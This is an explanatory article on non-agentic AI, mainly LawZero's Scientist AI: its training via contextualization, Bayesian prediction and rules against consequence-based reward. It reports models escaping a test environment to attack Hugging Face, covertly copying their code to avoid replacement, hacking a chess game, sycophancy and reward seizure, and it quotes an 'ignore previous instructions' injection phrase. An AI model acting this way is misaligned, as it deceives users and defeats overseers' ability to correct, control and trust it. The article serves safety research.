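# Non-agentic AI: systems whose outputs are not chosen for their effects on the future

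## What is a non-agentic AI, and why would anyone want one?

A non-agentic AI is a system that predicts, explains and answers questions but never chooses an answer for the effects it will have. An *agent*, by contrast, chooses its outputs to bring about outcomes it prefers. Some researchers propose building very capable AI that is non-agentic. The most developed version is the Scientist AI, a design by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in 2025. They hope that such a system could do much of the scientific work people want from advanced AI without the risk of it pursuing something its makers never intended.

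"Agentic" also has a looser meaning in product marketing, where an AI agent is software that acts on a person's behalf and a chatbot only talks. Newsday reported that what counts as agentic varies by seller. In the safety literature, whether a system is agentic depends on how it arrives at its outputs. By that standard, a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned approval in training is somewhat agentic, even though it only talks.

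### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chance that a certain bank will fail within a year. Both know that 2 percent of banks of this type fail in a given year. That starting probability is a *prior*. Then the bank misses the deadline for filing its accounts. Half of the banks that go on to fail miss that deadline, compared with 5 percent of the banks that survive. Out of 1,000 such banks, 20 fail, and 10 of those miss the deadline. The other 980 survive, and 49 of those miss it. So 10 of the 59 banks that miss the deadline fail, or about 17 percent. That revised probability is the *posterior*, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for calculating it from the prior and the evidence.

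The honest forecaster announces a 17 percent chance that the bank will fail. The strategic forecaster privately reaches the same estimate, then considers how depositors would react to hearing 1, 17 or 60 percent. One who has bet against the bank says 60, which might start a run, and one who wants to protect the town's savings says 1, which might keep everybody calm. Both are strategic, whatever their motive, because they chose the number for its effects. Either way, the public hasn't learned how likely the bank is to fail.

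The honest forecast is about the future and also affects it, since people who hear 17 percent may move their money. The same is true of any useful output. For a system to be non-agentic, its *choice* of output must not depend on how much anyone likes the results that output would cause. The strategic forecaster, unlike the honest one, has a stake in what happens to the bank. If we reverse its bet so that it pays when the bank survives, its announcement drops from 60 percent to 1 percent, although nothing about the bank has changed.

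Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They separate predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from being an agent that makes predictions, possibly dishonest ones, to influence events. A non-agentic predictor can still model people's plans and deceptions and forecast the effects of its own answers. The paper uses "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic. Events that a calibrated predictor gives a 17 percent chance happen about 17 percent of the time. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data, a bad prior or too little computing power.

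In the bank example, if announcing the forecast changes what depositors do, 17 percent may stop being correct. Researchers call this problem performative prediction.

### Three pillars of agency

Real systems are harder to classify than the two forecasters. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, treats agency as a matter of degree that rests on three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

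Affordances are the actions a system can take. A scale can only display a weight. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from knowledge.

On this account, a system is goal-directed if it favors one outcome over another, all else being equal, and tends to behave in ways that produce the favored one. A chess engine qualifies because it ranks winning above losing. The contrasting example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its designers train it with a score called log likelihood, which for each case is the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the correct category. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, and the program scores best on average by stating exactly the probability that the evidence supports,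 which is 17 percent for the late-filing banks.

If the designers count every failed bank double, the best-scoring answer rises to about 29 percent. (In general, if the true probability is *p*, the best answer moves from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*).) Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier with this kind of artificial weighting does have a preference. Here the preference comes from the factor of two, which the designers added and which isn't in the data. But it is a limited preference. The 29 percent is biased, but the program doesn't select it to make depositors do anything, so by the standard of the two forecasters the program is still some way from being an agent.

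The safety claim is that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Fornasiere and colleagues don't work through the case of low intelligence. They note elsewhere that autonomous cars and coding agents already do harm through plain mistakes, so a less intelligent agent can still be dangerous, though it is less likely to outwit anyone.

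They offer this as a starting idea rather than a result, and it is much easier to apply to some pillars than to others. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, which is the purpose of the project. It can reduce affordances but can't eliminate them in a system that anybody uses, because an answer affects the world once a surgeon or a finance minister acts on it. The case for the Scientist AI therefore depends largely on whether someone can build a very intelligent system with almost no goal-directedness.

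### Why one goal leads to others

The classic argument against relying on giving an agent a good goal concerns *instrumental subgoals*, intermediate aims that a system acquires because they help it achieve its final one.

A capable machine given the strategic forecaster's job, with the goal that the bank survive, would compare plans by how likely the bank is to survive under each. It couldn't issue more calming announcements if its owners switched it off, so plans in which it keeps running would score higher. It would stop protecting the bank if its owners changed its goal, so plans that prevent the change would also score higher. Money, computers and a larger audience would all help it protect the bank. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives", and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea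 as "instrumental convergence".

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that first set out the Scientist AI, cites a sharper version by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, about a system that maximizes a reward signal. If the system can seize the mechanism that issues the reward, its optimal strategy is to do so and then protect itself so that the reward keeps coming.

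Choosing the goal more carefully may not solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. In goal misspecification, the developers write down something subtly different from what they meant. They probably can't avoid this entirely, since nobody knows how to state formally which behavior is unacceptable without listing every case, and a capable optimizer exploits the gaps. In goal misgeneralization, the stated goal is fine, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behavior throughout training and testing. The system's behavior departs from the stated goal only after release.

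These arguments establish what would serve a goal. They are less informative about how hard any particular machine will pursue it, and they apply only to systems that plan well enough to find the relevant steps. They still cover a wide range of systems, but not the honest forecaster. The forecaster ranks no outcome above another, so a plan in which the forecaster stays in the job scores no higher than one in which somebody else takes over.

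### How training produces goals that nobody chose

Developers don't set out to make language models protect themselves, but Bengio's blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 11, 2026) argues that each of the two stages of ordinary training can give a model self-protective goals.

The first stage is pretraining, which for text relies on *next-token prediction*. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every fragment (token) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on a large fraction of all the text ever digitized, the model has encyclopedic knowledge. It has also learned to continue text the way people would. People write in pursuit of goals, and self-preservation and control over one's own circumstances are pervasive themes in their writing.

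Fornasiere and colleagues say a next-token predictor is not an agent so long as it only models the distribution of human text. How a frightened employee would finish a letter is a factual question, and the model can answer it with probabilities that aren't chosen for their effects. The problem arises when a developer draws words from those probabilities and acts on them, because the system then does what the frightened employee would do. It imitates an agent, and with enough tools attached, it has the same effects as a real one. LawZero plans to address this with contextualization, which rewrites training data to keep "someone said X" separate from "X is true".

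The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard textbook definition from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which an agent selects actions, receives numerical rewards from its environment and seeks to maximize those rewards over time. According to Bengio, developers of language models use the method in three ways. They reward private reasoning that leads to checkable right answers, the completion of tasks with software tools, and responses that human raters, or AI systems trained to predict those raters, approve of. The rewards only adjust the network, but after training the system still behaves as if it were receiving them.

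Approval is the vaguest of these targets and perhaps the most troublesome. Raters often prefer text that agrees with them to text that is true, so training for their approval encourages sycophancy. Raters can also miss flaws, which favors behavior that hides them. Self-preservation may then arise because it helps a system achieve other goals, or because the system picked up the habit from human writing. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he is using shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

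LawZero calls this outcome *implicit agency*. Bengio and colleagues define it as goal-directed behavior that the designers didn't explicitly specify, and they add that the system's stated outputs may not reveal it.

The September post responded to a run of incidents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their ability to exploit vulnerable software had instead broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited. Bengio's general explanation of such behavior is that training with reward makes a system search, approximately, for the actions that best achieve its goals, and that a larger model with longer training searches better. If he's right, such incidents should become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers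 change how they train them.

He presents this as a set of hypotheses, which seems right. We can't tell from an incident like this how much of the behavior came from imitation and how much from reward, and ordinary security failures contributed to the harm whatever the cause. But the case for a non-agentic design doesn't depend on the exact proportions, because LawZero's training plan aims to prevent both imitation and reward from producing such behavior.

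### Where other authors draw the line

LawZero's definition is one of several in use. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. The differences matter here because an honest forecaster would be partly an agent under some definitions and fully an agent under one.

The view closest to LawZero's is probably the one in Yudkowsky's *Advanced nonagent*, a 2016 entry on the forum LessWrong. The entry lists five things that a standard agent does: observe reality, build a model from its observations, forecast the effects of possible actions, choose among those actions by the value of their consequences, and carry out its choice. Yudkowsky calls a cognitively powerful program that does only some of these an advanced nonagent. In these terms, the Scientist AI observes, models and, when asked, forecasts the effects of an action,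 but it does not choose actions or carry them out.

Other definitions put more emphasis on foresight. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) borrows a notion of "functional agency" with three conditions, one of which is a model of how actions relate to outcomes. Any good honest predictor has such a model. It falls outside the definition only because the system must also generate actions toward an objective. Instead of a yes-or-no definition, Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification (the system receives a goal without instructions for reaching it), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They include making predictions over a long time horizon in long-term planning, so the length of the forecast would give some agency to a program that forecasts sea levels for the year 2100. LawZero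 wouldn't count the forecast's length as agency. Both groups agree that a system isn't guaranteed to be harmless just because its task is prediction. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that even simple predictive algorithms, depending on how developers train them, can follow incentives to shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

*Weeping Agents* (pleiotroth, 2024), another LessWrong post, poses a more direct challenge. It defines agents as "mechanisms by which the future influences the past". An agent guesses what could happen, judges which possibilities are desirable and acts now to make them real, so a possible future helps shape the present. (A commenter suggested saying that *possible* futures influence their own logical pasts, and pleiotroth accepted the rewording.) The definition resembles LawZero's, but pleiotroth draws the opposite conclusion from it,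 that a faithful model of a world with agents in it becomes an agent by logical necessity. The facts about such a world include actions that agents chose by simulating the future. A model that reports those facts passes on the future's influence, whatever the model's purpose and whether or not anything inside it steers toward an outcome.

In the bank example, suppose depositors plan to withdraw their savings on Friday because they expect a failure, and the honest forecaster learns of the plan and raises the estimate. The announcement now depends on a future that the depositors imagined. pleiotroth counts this as agency, but LawZero doesn't, because the forecaster didn't choose the number for its effects. LawZero's wording seems more useful for safety. The argument about instrumental subgoals applies only to systems that rank outcomes and select outputs accordingly, and reporting other people's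 plans involves neither. A history book also describes people's plans, and that doesn't make it an agent. Whichever wording we use, pleiotroth is right that once a world contains agents who react to what they hear, several different predictions may each be self-consistent, and something has to determine which of them the model gives.

Skilled behavior alone doesn't show whether a system is an agent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) ties agency to planning, and counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, as a clear case. It leaves open whether AlphaStar, which carries out complex strategies over long stretches of the video game StarCraft, really represents long-term consequences and acts in light of them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency at all depends on the observer's frame of reference.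 Even if that is not true in general, a version of it applies to LawZero's plans. A predictor can be non-agentic when considered alone, while the larger program that calls it and acts on its answers is clearly an agent.

### From oracle AI to LawZero

The idea of a powerful machine that only answers questions is older than the Scientist AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed such a system, which they called an oracle AI, and how people might control it. Bengio and colleagues describe work in this tradition as trying to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. Such a machine may have goals of its own, so the containment has to hold even if the machine works against it. The Scientist AI's designers want to intervene earlier, by training the contained system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

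Bengio turned to this line of research in 2023, after seeing how quickly private laboratories were advancing. In February 2025 he and twelve co-authors published the first full proposal, a long paper without equations. The system they describe combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts explicitly track uncertainty. Bengio and his co-authors expected the system to serve as a tool for scientists, as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose, and as an aid to research on building still more capable AI safely.

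LawZero followed in June 2025 (Booth 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*), with money from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Bengio wanted an organization that would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. The evidence that worried him then came mostly from experiments. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* mentions a model that learned it would be replaced and covertly copied its code to where the new version would run, and another that hacked the computer to win when it faced defeat at chess. He compared the non-agentic alternative to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

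In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. The formal safety argument, which appeared that summer, concerns one component, the Predictor, which takes a question and a context and returns a probability. LawZero says that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion is major because agents are part of the plan. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent on top of the Predictor, with similar guarantees.

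## How would a predictor without goals be trained?

LawZero proposes two changes to the usual way of training a language model. It would first rewrite the training text so that every claim is attributed to its source. It would then train the network to output the probabilities that the evidence supports, instead of predicting the words people are likely to write next. Bengio and colleagues (2026) present the plan as a list of requirements and leave many of the algorithms open.

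### From a sentence to a record

The sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" comes from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. Falling objects ordinarily accelerate at this rate, so if the ground were accelerating upward at the same rate, people would feel their usual weight without any gravity.

Ordinary pretraining would use text as it stands. Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if text saying that the Earth is flat flooded the internet. A model trained on that text would learn to assert that the Earth is flat, and every extra copy would make the problem worse and harder to fix later.

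Contextualization replaces the sentence with a record that the Flat Earth Society FAQ made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. All the training data takes this form, as statements that are either true or false, and the system has one true-or-false variable for each. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify as statements, but a record that Yoshua said "Hello!" does.

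Each record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven result. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. The pipeline treats a text as a communication act unless it is clearly a factual observation, so most of the web falls into this category. Scientific theories taken from journal articles do too, however well established they are.

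The strong default makes sense because a statement entered in the dataset as an observation has probability 1, and Bayesian updating on later evidence cannot lower that. If a falsehood were recorded as a fact, the predictor would treat it as certain until somebody rebuilt the dataset, whereas recording a truth as a communication act would only weaken it as evidence.

The boundary around verified facts is less clear than the definition suggests. One of the paper's examples is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is a conclusion from many measurements rather than a single measurement or a theorem. Bengio and colleagues allow the pipeline's designers to treat some scientific statements as facts, so the designers have to decide which conclusions are well enough established. The researchers expect occasional errors and suggest data-quality checks and more cautious answers to address them.

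The format may also help against prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in a document an AI system will read. After contextualization, "ignore previous instructions" is just a record of what some web page contained. The protection would probably be only partial, since an attacker could also target the contextualizer.

### How the claim gets a probability

The record doesn't show whether the Earth really is accelerating upward. In the Scientist AI, this is a hidden (*latent*) variable, meaning a statement whose truth the Predictor has to estimate because the data doesn't give it directly.

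To use invented numbers, suppose the claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the society would publish it with probability 95 percent if it were true and 90 percent if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, the record raises the claim's probability only to about 1.06 in 1,000, because the society would probably have published it either way.

Further evidence comes from measurements of gravity, which is about 9.78 m/s² near the equator and 9.83 near the poles. A flat slab accelerating as one piece would give the same reading everywhere. If the chance of seeing this difference is 1 in 10,000 under the flat-Earth claim (because somebody botched the measurements) and 99 percent otherwise, the claim's probability drops to about 1 in 10 million. The society's statement barely changed the probability, because the society would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was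 true.

By the same arithmetic, labeling the sources isn't enough to keep a large volume of flat-Earth text from misleading the Predictor. Each recorded post multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 95/90. If the Predictor treated the posts as independent evidence, 128 of them would raise the claim's probability from 1 in 1,000 to roughly even odds. To avoid this, the Predictor needs an explanation in which the posts share a cause, such as one FAQ that thousands of people copied. The copies together then count for little more than the original.

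This is one reason the design uses causal models. A causal model here is a program that uses an equation to compute each variable from its causes and some random noise. The prior assigns probability to all such programs and favors those with short descriptions. Adding a second force that varies with latitude could reconcile the flat-Earth claim with the gravity readings, but the resulting theory takes longer to describe and so starts with a lower probability.

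When two theories fit all the past data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that it has no drive to run an experiment that would distinguish between them. A human scientist would usually want to run that experiment, and a person using the system could still decide to.

### The training target

Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, Bayes' theorem determines a probability for every question that they bear on. Bengio and colleagues call this set of answers P_n, where *n* is the number of records. The Predictor, Q, is a network that tries to approximate it. Training minimizes an objective J, a number that measures how far Q is from P_n:

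J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

A predictor gets a perfect score only if it gives the exact posterior probability on every question. Understating the probability of a bank failure to keep depositors calm would raise the loss J, and so would repeating a popular error with more confidence than the evidence supports.

This requirement doesn't give a formula for J. Nobody can compute P_n for a dataset of this size, so training can't compare Q's answers with those of P_n. Part of the solution is to look for inconsistencies, which errors often produce. Suppose Q gives statement A a probability of 50 percent, B a probability of 40 percent if A is true, and "A and B" a probability of 30 percent. The third number should equal the product of the first two, which is 20 percent. Training can reduce the discrepancy without anyone knowing which of the three numbers is wrong.

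A set of probabilities can be consistent and still have nothing to do with the evidence, so J also has to tie the answers to the prior and the data. How to do that efficiently for a large network is an open problem, which the paper lists as future work.

The dataset doesn't change during training, so more computing power can bring Q closer to P_n, but bringing P_n closer to the truth requires more or better data.

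LawZero also plans to start from a network with random weights, because an existing language model would already have learned from text in which claims and facts look alike. But starting over is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data could still provide useful evidence about the approach.

### The Explainer proposes, the Predictor judges

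A neural network's immediate answer to a hard question may be incoherent or badly wrong on unfamiliar material. The design therefore adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden variables that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor then assigns them probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator.

Suppose someone asks whether the Flat Earth Society will still publish its claim in 2030. The Explainer might propose the hidden variable "the society's members remain committed to the theory". If the Predictor gives that 80 percent, and gives continued publication 95 percent if the members stay committed and 20 percent if they don't, the answer is

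0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

With more variables, there are soon too many combinations to add up in this way. The system would instead sample several small sets of hidden statements, calculate an answer from each and average the answers, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. It can also show the user which statements it relied on. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statement could be a sketch of a proof, which may justify more confidence than the network's first guess.

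During training, whenever a record says that somebody asserted a claim, the Explainer must also include "the claim is true" among the hidden variables. For the FAQ record, it must include the statement that the Earth is accelerating upward, along with any others it proposes, such as one about the members' commitment. The Predictor must then give this statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the records.

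Without this rule, the network might do well by learning only what flat-Earthers tend to write. It would then be imitating human text again, though the text would have source labels.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can produce misleading or even self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them properly. They compare this with proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

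How well the comparison holds depends on the quality of the Predictor. If its probabilities were perfectly coherent, the Explainer's choice of hidden variables wouldn't matter, because averaging over any of them would give the same answer. A real Predictor will be imperfect, so different choices may give different answers. An Explainer that always left out the embarrassing hypothesis could then bias the result, even if the Predictor assigned fair probabilities to every statement it received.

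### What training may not contain

A training process can aim at honest answers and still reward dishonest ones by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones. In practice, it excludes several common techniques:

- Reinforcement learning on the results of deployment. Nobody may reward the Predictor because users liked an answer, a patient recovered or a company made money.
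- Choosing between saved versions of the network, known as checkpoints, by how they perform after release. The choice has to rest on measurements from the fixed dataset.
- Adding the results of the Predictor's own answers to its dataset during the same training run. They can enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary records, and the next Predictor can train on those.
- Sending a training signal back through a deployed prediction. The Predictor can estimate what would follow if it announced 60 percent, but training can't then adjust the announcement to get a better result.

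Under a separate design rule, the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. Its answer depends only on the current question and context, which makes it harder for the Predictor to carry out a plan over many conversations. The surrounding code may still put a history of earlier questions into the context, where people can inspect it.

Choosing checkpoints by later results can favor forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict, which is why it is banned even though checking forecasts against what happened is normally good practice. In the earlier bank example, suppose one saved version gives a 17 percent chance of failure, which is correct for banks of this kind. Another always gives 99 percent, and its published forecasts reliably cause runs that bring the banks down. The first version's average logarithmic penalty is about 0.46 per forecast, while the second's is about 0.01 because the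 banks nearly always fail after its forecasts. A developer who kept the version with the better record after release would keep the one that causes bank failures.

The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences. After training, ordinary code around it, called a scaffold, can use those answers to withhold something dangerous. The restriction applies to what shapes the Predictor itself. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the resulting training signal as *myopic*, meaning that it depends only on how accurately the Predictor answers the current question. The 2026 paper also expresses the idea mathematically as a symmetry between possible futures.

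The rule is easier to enforce in training code than on an organization. If a company drops a training recipe because customers disliked its forecasts, the company has selected for consequences, even if no line of code contains a reward. Bengio and colleagues don't want deployment outcomes to shape the choice of future Predictors, but later datasets and design decisions will presumably reflect experience with earlier systems.

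### Separating the past from the future

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build an objective that follows the rule. It divides the Predictor's answers into two groups. Q_past covers the dataset, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it, and Q_future covers what will happen next, including the effects of the Predictor's own answers. The objective is then

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

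Here D_n is the fixed dataset. The J_past term fits explanations to the data, and the J_future term covers what those explanations imply for the future. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the total error. The sg stands for *stop-gradient*, a standard machine learning operation that lets a calculation use a number while training treats it as a constant, so J_future can use the Predictor's explanations of the past but can't change them.

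The stop-gradient prevents training from changing an estimate about the past to make a forecast look better. For example, let *a* be the estimated probability that depositors were already nervous last month, and suppose the past data supports 0.2. Let *f* be a related forecast that should equal *a*, but which the half-trained network currently puts at 0.5. If the total error is (*a* − 0.2)² + (*f* − *a*)² and training may change *a* to reduce both terms, *a* moves to 0.35. With the stop-gradient, *a* stays at 0.2, and training can reduce the second term only by moving *f* toward 0.2.

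This error is more worrying when the Predictor's answers influence the world. A false explanation of the past might lead to answers that make the future easier to predict. If errors in predicting the future could change explanations of the past, training might favor the false explanation because of its effects. The stop-gradient prevents this by keeping those errors from changing the explanations.

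The split works only if each future variable shares its causal mechanism with some past variable, a requirement the paper lists separately. This is plausible for gravity, which will presumably work in 2030 as it did in 1930. The requirement is harder to apply to banks or governments, where the stable mechanisms may be several levels more basic than any that historians or economists have described.

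The formula separates two groups of answers, but in practice a single network may produce both with the same weights. An update that improves a forecast would then also shift some explanations of the past, even with the stop-gradient in place. Separate networks would avoid this but lose some of the benefit of shared knowledge. Bengio and colleagues accept other methods that achieve the same separation. They say they haven't yet analyzed whether the construction satisfies their formal symmetry condition.

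### Would the answers be accurate?

Removing bad incentives doesn't guarantee that a predictor is accurate. A program that answers 50 percent to every question doesn't choose its answers for their consequences, but it is useless. The 2026 paper therefore makes a separate argument for accuracy, which it defines in three parts. The Predictor must approach P_n, it must allow for the intended meaning of each question, and its answers must rarely be confident where those of P_n are not.

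Roughly, the argument is that contextualization turns unreliable text into true records, which gives the Predictor a well-defined posterior to approximate. The hidden truth variables push the Predictor to explain why people said things instead of imitating them. With enough computation, its answers approach the posterior, and unwarranted confidence becomes rare. Several steps of this argument rest on premises that Bengio and colleagues support with informal reasoning and want to test empirically.

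One such premise is that, with enough data, the best causal models should give facts about the world a central role. Suppose that laboratories in six countries report that a compound lowers blood pressure. A theory in which the compound does lower it explains all the reports at once, while a theory that contains only the reports has to account for each one separately. Facts also constrain one another because they have to be consistent, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said will both be accurate.

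This seems right in general, but facts could dominate the explanations even if the truth of a particular claim hardly helped to explain anything. The paper's "facts" include what people believe and want. The best explanation of the flat-Earth FAQ is that the society's members believe the theory, and the shape of the Earth explains very little about it. In the earlier calculation, the record changed the odds by only about 6 percent, which would give training very little to learn from.

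A related objection is that the variable labeled "the claim is true" might come to stand for something else, such as "experts accept the claim". For about thirty years, textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. In 1956 two researchers counted 46. A Predictor trained on the older textbooks might have learned a variable that tracked expert opinion perfectly but was wrong about the number of chromosomes.

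The paper's reply is that a variable with the wrong meaning should fit the evidence badly. A single meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, logical implications, measurements and reports from many sources, and the true meaning should be the simplest one that does. But a variable that meant "what experts believe" would also fit the paraphrases and translations. The evidence distinguishes expert opinion from the truth mainly where someone has measured the thing directly, as with the chromosome count. The reply is therefore strongest in fields with many direct measurements.

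The method therefore assumes that factual wording will generalize. Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data consists of communication acts. The Predictor might be trained on millions of records about why a king went to war, but no factual observations of his motives. When someone asks for the real reason, it has to answer in a form that rarely or never appeared in its training data for that domain.

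Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor will have been trained even in such cases, because the Explainer must include the truth of each asserted claim as a hidden variable. They also rely on language being compositional, so that a system that has learned what "is true" means for blood pressure, and what "wanted the throne" means in historical records, may be able to combine the two. Existing language models are quite good at combining familiar words in new ways.

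Practice doesn't guarantee the right answer, however. Under the rule, the Predictor must give the king's motive a probability, but no observation will ever show whether that probability was right. For such questions, the paper claims only that the answer will approach the posterior. If the evidence is thin, the posterior should be uncertain, and the proper answer may spread probability widely across several motives.

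The remaining premise is that the Predictor converges to P_n given enough training. The standard objection is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and real data is finite. Bengio and colleagues accept both points and claim accuracy only in the limit, as data and computation grow without bound. For a finite system, they recommend safety margins and abstention.

They do prove that, as training continues, failures of overconfidence become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a failure is a question on which Q gives more than 95 percent while P_n gives less than 90, or on which Q gives less than 5 percent while P_n gives more than 10. The proof is short because every failure involves a gap of more than 5 percentage points, and the convergence premise already implies that gaps of any fixed size become rare. The result still allows serious overconfidence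 on unusual questions.

A similar limitation applies to the safety margins. If we know that Q is within 3 percentage points of P_n, then an answer of 17 percent puts P_n between 14 and 20 percent, which is precise enough for many decisions. But measuring this error in a large network is also left to future work, and until that is possible, it is hard to say how wide a margin should be.

Moral claims raise a different problem, because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false. The pipeline can record that someone said it without settling that question. It is less clear how the system would respond when a user asks whether torture *is* wrong. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and they do not guarantee that the system would find the moral truth, if there is one.

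They also argue that the Scientist AI needn't be less capable than a language model trained on the same material, because contextualization only adds information. To recover ordinary next-word prediction, one can ask for the probability that the text continues with a given word, whatever comes after it. Repeating this for every word gives the usual distribution. A good enough Predictor could therefore do what a language model does, but training one might not cost the same, and the paper has no experiments on that point.

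### What has been tested so far

There appears to be no published prototype or test of contextualization. The 2026 paper gives no complete algorithm for it and leaves testing it empirically to future work. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, on a different subject. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. This result may matter for whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it isn't evidence about the flat-Earth record.

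Bengio and colleagues describe some informative tests. Experimenters could ask a Predictor about the same statement in two forms, once as a fact and once as something a source said, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also translate a question, rephrase it or ask about its logical opposite, and look for contradictions. The hardest and probably most useful test would be to ask for facts in a domain where the training data contained almost nothing but sources' claims.

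*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a small-scale version of the underlying question. It trains a simple network on sequences of two short claims, each pairing a subject with an attribute, and varies how often the attributes are true. It then tests whether the network can recover the truth of the first claim and use it to predict the second, partly by fitting simple classifiers to the network's internal states. The setup has no Explainer and no source labels. Adding labels, and then making some sources unreliable, would bring it much closer to LawZero's proposal with little extra work.

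LawZero says it is building the system step by step and will evaluate each component at increasing scales. In July 2026, it announced a donation from the chipmaker NVIDIA of computing resources that it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

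## Can indifference to consequences be defined exactly?

LawZero's training plan forbids any signal that favors a predictor because of the effects of its answers. The rule specifies what to leave out of training, but not how an indifferent predictor would behave. A mathematical definition would let researchers prove or disprove that a design is indifferent. Several definitions exist, but most remove something from the system's view of the world that a good forecaster often needs, such as later results or other people's reactions.

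### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 90 percent and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way 25 percent of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability

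0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and heading left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse heads right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it heads left. It also switches if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would behave like the real one at first, but it wouldn't switch.

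Similar experiments can reveal what the mouse is after. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from every square, the real mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

The strategic forecaster in the bank example is clearly an agent by this test. If depositors panicked at a forecast of 75 percent instead of 60, a forecaster that had bet against the bank would announce 75. The honest forecaster is harder to classify, because its number may also change if the depositors' new reactions alter the real risk.

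Kenton and colleagues' method classifies the "critic" in a reinforcement learning system as an agent, even though it is a pure predictor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its objective is to match the actual reward. Its predictions would change if actions led to different states, so it counts as an agent with accuracy as its goal. The same reasoning would probably apply to the training of any predictor, including LawZero's. The definition alone doesn't settle the safety question, which is whether the system achieves accuracy by describing the world or by changing it.

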